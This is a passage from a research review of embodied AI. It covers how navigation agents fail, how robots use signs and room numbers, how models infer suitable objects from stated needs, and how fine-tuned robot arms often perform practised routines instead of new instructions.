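Older, specially trained systems lose much of their performance outside a simulator. Wang and colleagues tested representative systems in ten real scenes. The success rate of one that converts ordinary camera images directly into movements fell from 61% in simulation to 22%. The instructions were no harder to understand in the real scenes, so most of that loss presumably came from errors in seeing and moving. A system that separates choosing a place to go from driving there succeeded in 51% of the real trials.

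### Which ability failed first?

A run can contain many mistakes, most of which may be harmless. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, developed a way to find the one that mattered. They tested three navigation systems in simulated homes, using instructions written by a language model. For every step, they worked out what the agent should have perceived, remembered, planned and done, taking the correct plans from an expert program with a full map.

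If a run failed, they went back to a mistake, replaced the agent's output with the correct one and let the agent continue. A mistake counted as a cause if correcting it turned the failure into a success. When there were several such mistakes, they blamed the earliest. If $C$ is an ability and $t$ a step, the cause of the failure is therefore

$$(C^*,t^*)=\text{the pair }(C,t)\text{ with the smallest }t\text{ for which correcting }C\text{ at }t\text{ rescues the run.}$$

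In one perception failure, the agent stood in front of the mirror it was looking for, did not recognize it and walked away. In a memory failure, an agent that had to go from one bedroom to another reached the second, forgot that it had started in the first, and left. A planning failure might be a route so long that the agent runs out of steps, and a decision failure is a move that departs from the agent's own plan.

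The table gives each ability's share of the failures, calculated from the published counts. The "random" rows use randomly generated instructions, and the "targeted" rows use instructions found by searching for ones likely to cause failures.

| System | Instructions | Failures | Perception | Memory | Planning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ApexNav | random | 81 | 25% | 20% | 24% | 31% |
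| MGDM | random | 77 | 30% | 20% | 24% | 26% |
| Mem2Ego | random | 71 | 30% | 16% | 24% | 31% |
| ApexNav | targeted | 251 | 29% | 26% | 21% | 24% |
| MGDM | targeted | 245 | 31% | 23% | 20% | 26% |
| Mem2Ego | targeted | 234 | 26% | 18% | 28% | 27% |

No single ability explains most failures, and memory causes the fewest in the random tests. The random rows better show how often each kind of failure occurs, because the targeted search is designed to shift away from abilities for which it has already found many failures. This makes the shares more even.

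As a check, Chen and colleagues supplied the correct outputs for the abilities they had blamed, which repaired between 81% and 97% of the failures. The rate fell short of 100% even though they blamed an ability only if correcting it had rescued the run, perhaps because some rescues depend on chance. Some of the mistakes counted as planning errors may also be reasonable guesses that turned out badly, since an expert with a full map knows things that no newcomer to the building could know.

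The method's main limitation for goals given as concepts is that it has no separate category for misunderstanding the instruction. If an agent labelled the display case correctly but took it for the information panes, the method would probably record a planning error, since the agent would then plan a route to the wrong place.

### Labels, arrows and exit signs

In one of Claude Opus 5.5's failures, the described route seemed to end at a window. The agent disregarded the instruction to turn left and went to a doorway with an exit sign that it had noticed at the start. The sign made the doorway conspicuous but was unrelated to where the speaker wanted the agent to go.

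Signs provide different kinds of evidence. A number on a door is nearly conclusive about which room it is, because room 359 is the room with that label. An arrow beside the word "Exit" only shows which way to look. The exit may be around two corners, or someone may have locked it since the sign went up.

Robots could use signs before large language models became common. In *Robot Navigation in Unseen Spaces using an Abstract Map* (2020), a robot had to "find the lion" in a mock zoo it had never seen. It started near the "Exit" and estimated where the lion was, then updated its estimate as it found labels and signboards, until it reached the lion's label. Its shortest run was 44.5 m.

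### Reading signs and asking people

*Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans* (Chandaka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes ReasonNav, a robot that looks for a numbered room in a large building. It builds a map as it drives and uses a detector to find doors, signs and people. It adds these to a list, along with the edges of the explored area. A VLM receives the list and a picture of the map and chooses which item to visit next.

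At a door, the robot reads the label, and at the edge of the explored area it looks around. When it reaches a person, it asks for directions aloud and notes the answer. At a sign, it reads each arrow and converts it into a compass direction, which, unlike "left", stays correct when the robot turns. For example, if the robot is facing east and an arrow for rooms 300 to 320 points left, it records that those rooms are to the north.

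In two university buildings, the full system found the right room in 7 of 12 trials, while the version that couldn't use signs or people found it once. In a simulated hospital, the full system succeeded in 8 of 14 trials and the other version in 6, a difference that could easily be chance. Both versions could read door labels, so the comparison shows the value of being directed towards the room, not just of recognizing it.

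False detections were the most common cause of failure in the real buildings, making up 33% of the causes the researchers counted. Missed detections made up 27%, and wrong directions from people made up 13%. The detector often mistook posters for signs or room labels, and the robot wasted time going over to read them. A robot looking for an exit would face the same problem with a poster about fire safety.

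### Guessing from room numbers

Sometimes no sign mentions the destination, but the numbering gives it away. If the doors on the left are 601, 603 and 605, room 621 is probably further along the same side. Cao, Kumar and Curtis (2026), in *Follow the Signs*, had a language model look for such patterns in a grid map that contained the text of the signs and door labels seen so far. The model predicts where the room is on the map relative to the robot: to its right, to its left, above it or below it. The program multiplies all earlier confidence values by a factor $\alpha$ below 1, then adds 1 to every cell in the predicted direction:

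$$c_{\text{new}}=\alpha\,c_{\text{old}}+\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the cell is in the predicted direction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

It also resets a cell to zero once the robot has seen that the room isn't there. The robot heads for the area with the highest confidence, or for the nearest unexplored edge if there is no useful prediction.

This rule lets the robot reverse direction when later predictions disagree with earlier ones. If $\alpha=0.8$ and we ignore the robot's own movement, two predictions of "right" give the right side a confidence of $0.8+1=1.8$. One prediction of "left" changes the values to 1.44 on the right and 1 on the left, so the robot keeps going right. A second changes them to 1.15 and 1.8, and the robot turns back. The agent that followed the red carpet had no comparable rule for acting on its uncertainty.

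Across seven maps, the method had an SPL of 0.745, compared with 0.596 for a robot that just explored. But the exploring robot always found the room, while the robot that used room numbers sometimes ran out of time. On a map of real offices, room 617 was near rooms 600A to 600C, which misled the model. Its SPL there was 0.53, slightly lower than the 0.56 for plain exploration.

Cao and colleagues also ran the method on a real robot, which started near a lift and found room 621. They had entered the walls, room numbers and signs into the map by hand, and the robot uncovered them as it moved. The run therefore tested the reasoning about numbers, but not whether a robot can read signs with its camera.

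### Following arrows

In *SignNav*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the other half of the problem, turning an arrow into movement. They used a program to add signs at corners and junctions in scans of 20 large indoor spaces, such as hospitals and offices. The signs show arrows but no text. The agent receives its camera image and a box around the relevant arrow, so it doesn't need to work out which arrow applies to its destination.

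Sun and colleagues trained a network called START to imitate correct routes. One part relates the arrow to the scene, because a left arrow on a distant sign doesn't mean the robot should turn left immediately. Another part stores recent images and moves, since the robot often has no sign in view. In new buildings, the network reached the destination in 47% of runs without the memory and 72% with both parts. After further practice that included recovering from its own mistakes, its success rate rose to 80%. A system with hand-written rules scored 67%, and an agent based on the open model Qwen3 scored 30%. The researchers avoided closed models because of the cost, so these results do not show how well a frontier model would follow arrows.

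The program chose the direction of each arrow from the correct route, so following the arrows always led to the destination, in both training and the test. This is the same weakness as in the shops with one door. An agent that had learned only to follow arrows would get a perfect score, and the problem would go unnoticed until the agent met an outdated sign. In a trial in a real office building, the robot did follow signs to the "Lifts", while a separate model read the signs and decided when the robot had arrived.

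### Has anyone tested a robot on finding the exit?

No published study appears to have tested whether a robot can find its own way out of an unfamiliar building. In the closest tests, robot dogs have left rooms through a visible doorway, and other robots have followed signs to lifts and numbered rooms.

*Bridging the Indoor-Outdoor Gap* (2026) tests the reverse journey, from outdoors into a building. The robot receives a short request such as "Go to the nearby cafe" or "I want to deposit money", and has to find the right business and go in through its entrance. It has a front-facing camera but no GPS or map. Several businesses are often in view at once, and the entrance can be hard to pick out. A robot trying to leave a building would have a different problem, because the way out is usually hidden behind other doors.

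Evacuation research has used real exits, but not to test whether a robot understands them. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), a robot led people towards one of two exits in an office and laboratory area. Both had standard exit signs, and one was the door the participants had entered through. A person controlled the robot remotely throughout, so the robot did not choose the exit.

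Researchers could use the same floor to test the robot by asking it either to go back out the way it came in or to lead someone to the nearest signed exit. They would start it where the two requests call for different doors, then cover one of the signs and repeat both requests. A robot that had only learned to go to exit signs would change its destination even when asked to leave the way it came in.

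## What happens when the goal is a need or a function?

Unlike a route description or a sign, "I am thirsty" doesn't name a destination or an object, so the robot has to work out what kind of object would help as well as where to find one. This gives it more freedom, since water, tea and apple juice would all do, but also more ways to go wrong.

### From "find a bottle" to "I am thirsty"

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced this task as demand-driven navigation in *Find What You Want*. They pointed out that ObjectNav works only if the user knows the object's name and the home contains one. A guest may ask for a bottle of water when the kitchen has none. In their account, a person has a need, thinks of an object that would meet it, and then asks for that object. Demand-driven navigation gives the robot the need itself, so the person doesn't have to think of an object.

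Let $G(d,o)=1$ if object $o$ meets need $d$, and 0 otherwise. Several objects can meet one need, and one object can meet several needs. In real life the user decides whether an object meets a need, but an experiment requires fixed answers. Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 propose needs and suitable objects for a simulator with 109 usable object categories, then corrected and extended the results by hand. This produced about 2,600 needs, each with a list of objects that meet it.

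Their robot relied on the idea that objects meeting the same need share an attribute. A stove, an oven and a microwave all heat things, so a robot can look for "heats food" instead of three separate targets. A network turned each pair of a need and an object into a list of numbers, $z(d,o)$. Training pulled the numbers for ("I am thirsty", tea) towards those for ("I am thirsty", juice). It pushed them away from the numbers for ("I am thirsty", chair), and also from those for tea paired with a need it doesn't meet. Methods of this kind minimize

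$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s(z,z^+)}}{e^{s(z,z^+)}+\sum_j e^{s(z,z_j^-)}},$$

where $s$ measures similarity, $z^+$ should be close to $z$, and each $z_j^-$ should be far from it. Because the need is part of the input, tea can resemble juice for one request and not for another.

The network learned without pictures, from needs and object names that GPT-3.5 had written. It could still be used in the simulator because CLIP gives a picture of tea and the word "tea" similar numbers. In new homes and with new requests, the robot stopped near a suitable object in 16.1% of searches, compared with 11.8% without the training on needs and objects and 3.5% for random moves. It also had to draw a box around the object, and it did both in only 6.0% of searches.

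Wang and colleagues also tried having GPT-3.5 name suitable objects in advance and then searching for those. Two systems that did this succeeded in 0.9% and 3.2% of searches, probably because many of the named objects were not in the home. Both systems were weak, but a better one would also have this problem, since a robot that has decided to look for bottled water before entering the kitchen may overlook the tea there.

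### What later systems changed

Later systems use a general model to match the need to what the robot can see. *CogDDN* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a detector to list the objects in view and a fine-tuned language model to pick any that met the need. The robot explored until the model picked an object, and then a second fine-tuned model moved the robot towards it one step at a time. When the robot hit an obstacle, a third model looked for the mistake and stored a corrected example for later training.

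In searches with new requests in new homes, this robot stopped near a suitable object 34.5% of the time, and 27.5% of the time it also drew a correct bounding box around the object. InstructNav, which adds a depth camera, stopped near a suitable object in 30.0% of searches. Huang and colleagues' robot did no worse with new requests than with familiar ones, but its success fell by a few percentage points in new homes, which they attribute mainly to the detector. Other researchers have made the task harder. *TP-MDDN* (2025) combines several needs in one long task, and *CitySeeker* (2025) moves the search to city streets.

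Huang and colleagues noticed that if someone asks for "something to hold my flowers" and there is no vase, a language model may suggest a mug. They considered this a poor suggestion for a home and fine-tuned the model to avoid such unusual substitutions. But a person without a vase might be glad of the mug. The training pushes the robot back towards the usual object for each need, which loses some of the advantage of stating a need. Ranking the mug below a vase, instead of rejecting it, would let the robot still suggest it when there is no vase.

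### 500 requests in four phrasings

*IntentionNav*, published in May 2026 by Lin Qian and colleagues, breaks the task into stages. It has 500 requests in 176 simulated indoor scenes, with targets from 64 categories. No request names its target. Each is phrased in four ways: formal, natural, casual and emotional. The robot starts from the same place for all four.

The researchers also labelled each request by the main cue it gives. The examples in this table are invented requests for a kettle:

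| Cue | Example | Requests | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event or activity | "My friends are coming round for tea." | 202 | 28.7% |
| The speaker's inner state | "I'm cold and I'd love a hot drink." | 167 | 25.1% |
| A physical condition | "This water is still cold." | 72 | 19.2% |
| Function or appearance only | "I need the thing with a spout that boils water." | 59 | 18.5% |

Three VLMs took turns in the same navigation system: GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The system supplied a detector, a map and a route planner, and ended a search after 30 steps if the robot had not stopped by then. The models' success rates were within 1.6 points of each other, so the averages over all 6,000 searches describe each of them fairly well:

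| Stage | Share of searches |
|---|---|
| Named the intended object | 48.3% |
| Came within 2 m of it at some point | 68.7% |
| Ended within 2 m of it | 24.9% |
| Ended within 1 m of it, with the object in view | 5.5% |

The agents came within 2 m of the target object more often than they identified it, so in at least 20% of searches ($68.7-48.3$) they must have come that close without identifying it. Coming within 2 m is therefore weak evidence that an agent understood the request. The distance is also measured in a straight line, so an agent 2 m away may be in the next room.

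The lowest figure may understate the robot's success. Lin Qian and colleagues measure the distance to the object's position rather than to its nearest edge. If that position is the centre, a robot touching a wide bed could still be measured as a metre away. Large furniture accounts for 113 of the 500 targets. But object size can't explain why the object was in view in fewer than half of the searches that ended within 1 m.

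To measure how much of the failure came from interpreting the need, the researchers reran Gemini on the formal requests and told it the target category. Success rose from 28.0% to 44.8%, so having to infer the object from the request lowered success by about 17 points. Even when told the category, the agent failed more than half the time. As in ObjectNav, agents often reached the target but failed to stop there.

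### Does the kind of cue matter?

The model scored about ten points higher on requests based on an event than on those that gave only a function. This may be because events are associated with familiar routines, such as making tea for guests, whereas with a function alone the model has to search for an object that fits it.

However, this comparison is less controlled than the one between phrasings. Each request has only one kind of cue, so the groups also differ in their targets and the targets' locations. Agents came within 2 m of the target in 80.9% of searches with function-only requests and in 56.7% of those with requests that described a physical condition, which suggests that some groups had easier locations. The sample is also small. With only 59 function-only requests, the standard error of their success rate is about $\sqrt{0.185\times0.815/59}\approx5$ points if we treat each request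 as a single trial. This overstates the uncertainty because each request was run several times, but the ten-point gap is still a rough estimate.

Phrasing made little difference on average, with success rates from 23.9% for casual requests to 26.7% for formal ones. Results for individual requests were much less consistent. Models succeeded with all four phrasings of only 5.6% to 9.6% of requests. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would do so for 25% of requests if success depended only on the request, and for $0.25^4\approx0.4\%$ if every attempt were an independent draw. Each model tried each phrasing only once, so it's unclear how much of the inconsistency came from wording and how much from ordinary variation between runs.

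### When several objects would do

"I need something to warm this food" could mean the microwave, the oven or the stove. *IntentionNav* accepts only one object per request, so Lin Qian and colleagues tried to remove ambiguous cases. In one check, Gemini 3 Flash received a photograph of the room, the target's category and the four phrasings, and judged whether a reader could pick out the target. But the model had been given the answer and saw only one photograph, so it could have overlooked an equally good object in another room. People then checked half of the requests.

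The paper gives no score for people trying to name the object from the request, so it is hard to know whether 48.3% shows poor reasoning or requests that reasonable people would also answer differently. If half of the requests had two equally good objects, an agent that understood every request and chose between them at random would name the accepted object only 75% of the time. The success rate also counts an agent that stops at the oven the same as one that gets stuck in a corridor. The agent at the oven may have done what the speaker wanted, or may have competently pursued the wrong thing, and the averages don't show how often either happened.

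Wang and colleagues' lists are better in this respect because any suitable object counts as correct. But the lists are fixed in advance, and a list of thirst-quenching objects can't show that someone who is thirsty at bedtime may not want tea.

### Does a model work out the function or remember it?

A robot can recognize a suitable object by recalling what that kind of object is for, or by working out what its shape and material allow. It has to recall what a microwave is for, since nothing about a metal box with a door shows that it heats food. Recall may not help with an unfamiliar tool, or with a familiar one in an unusual role.

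*AFFORDANCE 20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a text version of Twenty Questions. A model sees eight possible uses, such as "pierce through", and has to work out which one a hidden object allows. It can ask up to 20 yes/no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface, but not about what the object is. A second program answers from a list of the object's properties. The 1,009 games cover 454 objects and 59 uses, and exclude objects that depend on hidden mechanisms, such as microwaves and televisions.

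Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 15 models, won 45.9% of the games. GPT-5 won 35.5%, and most of the smaller open models won about a quarter or fewer. Five people who played 30% of the games won 64.2% of them on average. Random guessing would win 12.5%.

Models did much better when given the object's name. They scored between 54.6% and 75.6% on 295 of the games, rewritten as multiple-choice questions that included the name. So the models could often identify an object's use from its name when they could not infer it from its properties.

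This is not a pure comparison of memory and reasoning, because a player in the game also has to choose good questions. Jiang and colleagues measured how much each answer narrowed down the options. If $p_t(u)$ is the probability of use $u$ after question $t$, the information gained is

$$I_t=\sum_u p_t(u)\,\big[\log_2 p_t(u)-\log_2 p_{t-1}(u)\big].$$

An answer that narrows eight equally likely uses to four provides 1 bit of information, and identifying one of the eight takes 3 bits. The models' questions yielded useful information for about five turns and almost none after that. In some games, though, the models' reasoning failed. When the hidden object was a knife, MiniMax-M2.5 had learned enough by its fifth question to choose "pierce through" but chose something else.

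Models did best on uses that depend on one property. They won about half of the games about transmitting light or conducting heat, but only 3.8% of those about sinking in water, which depends on the material, whether the object is hollow and whether it absorbs water. A robot choosing a weight to hold something under water has to combine the same facts.

When four of the models reread games they had won, they could name the object in fewer than 10% of cases, so they had not been winning by identifying the object first. In 30 further games, the researchers changed a property so that a different use became correct, for example by making a blade soft and flexible. The four models won about as often overall as before and seldom chose the old use. They can therefore reason from properties to some extent, at least when no name is present to suggest an answer. A robot usually has both an object's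 name and its properties. A harder test would be to tell a model that the object is a knife with a rubber blade and see whether the model still recommends it for cutting.

### The name of a part

Robots also need to know which part of an object to use and what to do with it. Sattigeri (2026), in *GroundBench*, showed three OpenAI models pictures of 19 objects with movable parts, such as a washing machine with a door and buttons. The models had to give the action for a target part, for example pushing or pulling. Every version of the question in this table named the object, and some added the part's name, its location, or both. The table gives the number of correct actions out of 19:

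| Additional information | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Location of the part | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Name of the part | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Name and location | 16 | 13 | 17 |
| Name of the part, but no picture | 11 | 12 | 17 |

Always giving the most common action would have scored 10. Models scored above that when given the part's name, but none did when given its location, even though they repeated the location almost perfectly.

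The last row suggests why. In this set, part names such as "slider button" and "hinge door" are enough to determine the action, and GPT-5 did better without the picture than with it. It may have relied only on the general knowledge that people push buttons. GPT-4o mini seems to have used the pictures to some extent, since its score with both name and location fell from 16 to 9 when Sattigeri removed the pictures.

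In another test, Sattigeri asked GPT-5 about a different part of the same object, one that calls for a different action. GPT-5 gave the new part's action in 86% of 74 cases, so it was not just giving the object's usual action. But it failed all nine cases in which the action changed from pushing to lifting. It hardly ever answered "lift" in any test, so these failures may partly reflect a general bias against that label.

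With 19 objects, each one changes a score by more than five percentage points, and GPT-5 succeeded on three more objects when given the name than when given the location. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024 and the other two models from 2025. The result is still a useful warning for designers who pass a detector's output to a language model. If the detector labels a part correctly, the model may choose the right action without checking what the part looks like, and a wrong label could mislead it just as easily.

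### Unusual uses of ordinary things

Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityBench*, tested whether models can find a new use for a familiar object, such as cutting open a sealed box with the tip of a key. (This is Cheng Qian, not the Lin Qian of *IntentionNav*.) They used GPT-5.2 to describe about 3,800 household objects part by part, with each part's properties and possible uses. To make each task, they picked a use, had the model write a situation that called for it, and added 3 to 12 other objects that were supposed to be worse choices. They made about 14,000 tasks, all in text.

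The ten models tested chose the intended object 51.5% of the time on average, but chose both the intended object and the intended part only 19.1% of the time. Qwen3-32B did best on both measures, with 62.5% and 25.9%. GPT-5.2 scored 52.1% and 18.2% on tasks it had helped write. Models did worse on rarer uses and on uses a person would find less natural.

Ten people who tried 100 of the tasks chose the intended object 45.0% of the time, and the intended object and part 14.6%, which is below the best models, so these scores don't show that models are worse than people. The researchers attribute the low human scores to the effort of keeping track of so many written descriptions. But the task also accepts only one answer, and some of the "wrong" answers may have been reasonable. An automatic judge preferred the intended solution to the models' wrong answers in more than 95% of cases, but people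 who compared it with their own answers rated it only 3.58 out of 5 for persuasiveness.

In a sample of failures, the judge most often found that the chosen object could not physically do the job, or that the model had attributed a feature to the object that it lacked. Models also stopped searching too soon when they had to request each object's description instead of receiving them all at once. Both GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B chose an object after fewer than three turns on average. GPT-5.2's score fell from 14.2% to 8.3%, and Qwen3-32B's from 24.9% to 7.0%. A robot in a real kitchen also has to search this way, since it must open a drawer to find out what is inside.

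Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026), the same team, repeated the test with generated pictures in *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models*. Models could inspect a scene, then single objects, then close-ups of parts. Qwen3-VL-32B chose the intended object and part in 24.0% of 333 tasks, and GPT-5.4 in 19.2%. In three quarters of the cases where Qwen3-VL-32B chose the wrong object, it had already inspected the right one but failed to recognize it as the solution, so inspecting more objects would not have been enough.

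Training raised the score of a small model with four billion parameters from 15.6% to 41.7% on scenes and objects that were not in the training data. The researchers first taught the model to imitate careful inspections, then to prefer conclusions that the pictures supported over conclusions that were merely plausible. Part of the gain could have come from the model learning what the task makers tended to count as the best answer, since the training and test tasks came from the same collection of uses.

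### A mug as a scoop

Suppose someone without a scoop wants to move rice from a sack to a pot and says "I need something to get this rice out". A mug would work because it is rigid, hollow and open at the top. The *CreativityBench* results suggest that a model from 2025 or early 2026 would often consider a suitable object, but would less reliably identify which part of it performs the task. This matters for the mug because the robot has to hold the handle and push the rim into the rice.

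How the system describes the kitchen to the language model would also matter. A system that gives the model only a list of detected names depends on the model having learned that people sometimes scoop with mugs. Adding each object's shape and material could let the model infer that a mug would work, though the Twenty Questions games show that it may still fail to. If the designers have fine-tuned the model to avoid substitutes, as Huang and colleagues did, it may reject the mug even after identifying it as an option.

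None of these studies had a robot pick up an object and use it, so they don't test the whole mug example, from hearing the request to scooping the rice. The newest models they tested are GPT-5.4 and others from the first part of 2026, and they didn't include GPT-6 or any Claude model. Since GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came close to a human volunteer at finding household objects, current models may well do better on needs and unusual uses too. That still wouldn't show that they can tell which substitutes a speaker will accept. If the only mug is full of someone's coffee, a robot could empty it and scoop rice with it, but most people would rather the robot kept looking.

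## Do robot arms carry out the instruction or a familiar routine?

Once a robot has chosen the mug, it still has to pick it up. Many robot arms now run on a VLA that developers have fine-tuned on demonstrations of a few tasks in a few scenes. Such an arm may do what people ask while making little use of the instruction. Researchers can detect this only by changing the instruction.

### A test that an arm can pass without instructions

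Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks from 2023. Most studies use four suites of ten tasks each. In the Spatial suite, the arm always moves a black bowl, which starts in a different place in each task. In the Object suite, it picks out one grocery item, such as the alphabet soup, from several. All ten Goal tasks take place in the same scene, and each Long task has two parts.

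Several VLAs succeed in more than 90% of the standard tests, but these tests repeat the demonstrated tasks with the same instructions and almost the same layouts. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that in nine out of ten test scenes, the objects were on average within 2 cm of their positions in at least one demonstration. Outside the Goal suite, each scene also belongs to only one task. An arm that recognizes the scene can therefore succeed without understanding the instruction.

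*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models while changing one thing at a time, such as the camera angle, the lighting or the wording of the instructions. Rewording the instructions lowered success by 25 points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven changes. OpenVLA-OFT, an open VLA, fell only from 97% to 82%, apparently because it was ignoring the words rather than understanding the paraphrases. With no instruction at all, it did about as well as before on the Object suite. When Fei and colleagues changed the target, for instance from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce, its success fell almost to zero because it tended to carry out the original task.

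A model that reacts strongly to wording doesn't necessarily understand it either. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested two models with paraphrases, random English words, instructions for other tasks and no instruction. A small model called ACT, which had learned only from robot demonstrations, performed about the same every time. On two-arm tasks, π0.5 lost 64% of its original success with paraphrases and 88% with another task's instruction. The researchers were still scoring the original task, so a model that follows instructions should fail when given another task's instruction, but it should do as well with a paraphrase as with the original wording because both mean the same thing.

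### The requested task and the practised one

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, also removed the instructions from the original LIBERO tasks:

| Model | With instructions, average | No instruction: Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% | 69.1% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% | 51.7% |
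| π0 | 94.2% | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% | 18.5% |

The Goal suite is the exception. Its ten tasks share a scene, so an arm given no instruction has to guess which task to do and will be right at most a tenth of the time.

For their own benchmark, LIBERO-CF, the researchers wrote counterfactual instructions for 50 tasks that are possible in the old scenes. Some involve objects that had only been in the background, and others involve objects that the fine-tuning had never included. They recorded how often each arm completed the requested task and how often it completed the one it had practised in that scene:

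| Model | Requested task | Practised task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The arm running π0.5 touched the requested object in 31% of runs and the one it had practised with in 66%. Many runs therefore went wrong before the arm had to grasp anything.

An arm might also fail because it lacks the skill to handle the new object. To check this, Fang and colleagues removed the practised object from the scenes in one suite and repeated the same instructions. The three models' average success rose from 20% to 40%, and π0.5's rose from 24% to 54%. This is the same check as taking away the apples to see whether a robot can reach the stairway. Removing an object also clears some space on the table, which may explain a little of the gain, but the arms could evidently do many of these tasks once the practised object was gone.

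Fang and colleagues describe the problem with a version of Bayes' rule:

$$P(a\mid o,\ell)\propto P(a\mid o)\,P(\ell\mid a,o)$$

Here $a$ is a movement, $o$ is what the camera sees and $\ell$ is the instruction. The factor $P(a\mid o)$ is the probability of each movement without an instruction, and the other factor measures how well the instruction fits that movement. Suppose that after many demonstrations with the soup, $P(a\mid o)$ is 0.95 for reaching towards the soup and 0.05 for reaching towards the tomato sauce. If the words "tomato sauce" fit reaching towards the sauce ten times better than reaching towards the soup, the arm still has only a $0.5/(0.5+0.95)\approx 34\%$ chance of reaching towards the sauce.

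Robot training data make such lopsided habits likely. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *APT* that a demonstration contains many images, each paired with a movement, but only one instruction. A network therefore gets far more practice connecting images with movements than connecting words with movements.

### What the arm does instead

Chen's team, which is not the one that traced navigation failures to single mistakes, looked at what the arms do when they fail. Chen and colleagues distinguish changes that leave the required movement much the same, such as a paraphrase, from changes that call for a different one. They tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, another open VLA. These are averages over the four suites, calculated from the published results:

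| Test | Different movement needed? | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | no | 96% | 93% |
| Reworded instruction | no | 96% | 92% |
| Objects with a new appearance | no | 87% | 77% |
| Objects in swapped positions | yes | 27% | 1% |
| New task | yes | 26% | 20% |

The tests come from the LIBERO-PRO benchmark. Because of a bug, its published program gave the arm the old instruction but scored it on the new task. Chen and colleagues fixed the bug and showed that a scripted program could complete 90 of 100 new tasks in the Object suite, where π0.5 completed 11%. The bug may be one reason Xu and colleagues list success rates of at most 1% for π0.5 on new tasks. Any score from this benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers fixed the bug.

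Next, Chen and colleagues set up 381 probes, each with a deliberate change to the scene or the instruction, and labelled what π0.5 did:

| Behaviour | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The original task | 200 | 52% |
| Another practised task | 59 | 15% |
| A mixture of tasks | 5 | 1% |
| The changed task, exactly or nearly | 101 | 27% |
| No coherent movement | 16 | 4% |

The arm followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of the runs. This share rises to 87% without the two kinds of probe in which the familiar behaviour could still be correct. A second person independently labelled 117 of the runs and agreed in 91% of them on whether the behaviour was familiar or followed the change.

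The 59 runs that ended in another practised task are hard to explain if the arm ignores language. When the researchers changed several parts of a Goal instruction at once, the new wording affected what the arm did, but in 21 of 30 runs the arm carried out a different practised task that nobody had asked for.

The arm wasn't simply replaying a recording either. When the researchers moved the target by 10 cm, the arm followed it in 25 of 30 runs. When they swapped the target with another object, the arm usually took the object now in the target's old place. When they did both, putting the wrong object 10 cm from the target's old place, the arm smoothly adjusted its path and picked up the wrong object in all nine runs.

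### Looking up a routine

Chen and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the arm compares a new instruction $\ell$ with every instruction $\ell_j$ that it has practised, and carries out the routine that belongs to the closest one:

$$\pi_{\text{lookup}}(a\mid s,\ell)=\pi\big(a\mid k(\ell)\big),\qquad k(\ell)=\arg\min_j\, d\big(f(\ell),f(\ell_j)\big)$$

The function $f$ turns an instruction into numbers, $d$ measures the distance between two sets of numbers, and $s$ is the scene, which doesn't affect which routine is chosen. Suppose the arm has practised "put the bowl on the plate" and "put the bottle on the rack". If asked to put the bottle on the plate, it would perform whichever of these two routines has the instruction closer to the new one. A policy that followed the new instruction would find the bottle and the plate in the current scene and work out the movement from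 there. The real networks use the camera to adjust the routine, so the formula describes only how they choose it.

Training by imitation may not distinguish between these two policies. Both π0.5 and GR00T learn to turn random numbers $a_0$ into a demonstrated movement $a$ by gradual steps. At each step, the network predicts the difference $a-a_0$ from the partly transformed movement $a_t$ at time $t$, the scene and the instruction. Training penalizes the squared error, so the best prediction is an average over the demonstrations. If every instruction comes with nearly the same movement each time, then

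$$\mathbb{E}[a-a_0\mid a_t,t,s,\ell]\approx\mathbb{E}[a-a_0\mid a_t,t,k(\ell)].$$

The right-hand side depends only on the routine's key, not on the scene, so a network that looks up routines can have almost as small an error as one that interprets the scene. This is the same problem as in the example of the shops with one door, except that the proxy is a remembered movement instead of a sign.

If this explanation is right, more demonstrations of the same kind should not help. When Chen and colleagues increased the data from 25% to 100% of the original demonstrations, success with swapped positions or new tasks stayed at least 34 points below success on the original tasks. Reinforcement learning on the original tasks changed none of these scores by more than 4 points. The reward couldn't distinguish the two policies any better than the demonstrations had.

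### Swapping the internal state

The researchers also looked for the choice of routine inside the network. In π0.5, the vision-language part stores its results as numbers, which the movement-generating part then uses. For 45 runs in which the arm did another practised task instead of the instructed one, they compared these numbers with those that the ten practised instructions produced in the same scene. In 34 runs, the closest match was the instruction for the task the arm carried out. Comparing only the wording of the instructions identified that task in 22 runs.

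A stronger test replaced the stored numbers throughout a run with numbers from the start of a different task. The arm ended up nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 runs without the replacement. With GR00T, it did so in 121 of 200. So these numbers influence where the arm goes. But the replacement numbers came from the other task's starting image as well as its instruction, and they kept the movement part from getting a current view of the scene through the vision-language part. No arm completed the other task, so the test doesn't show that the numbers store a complete routine.

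### Does the scene decide, or do the words?

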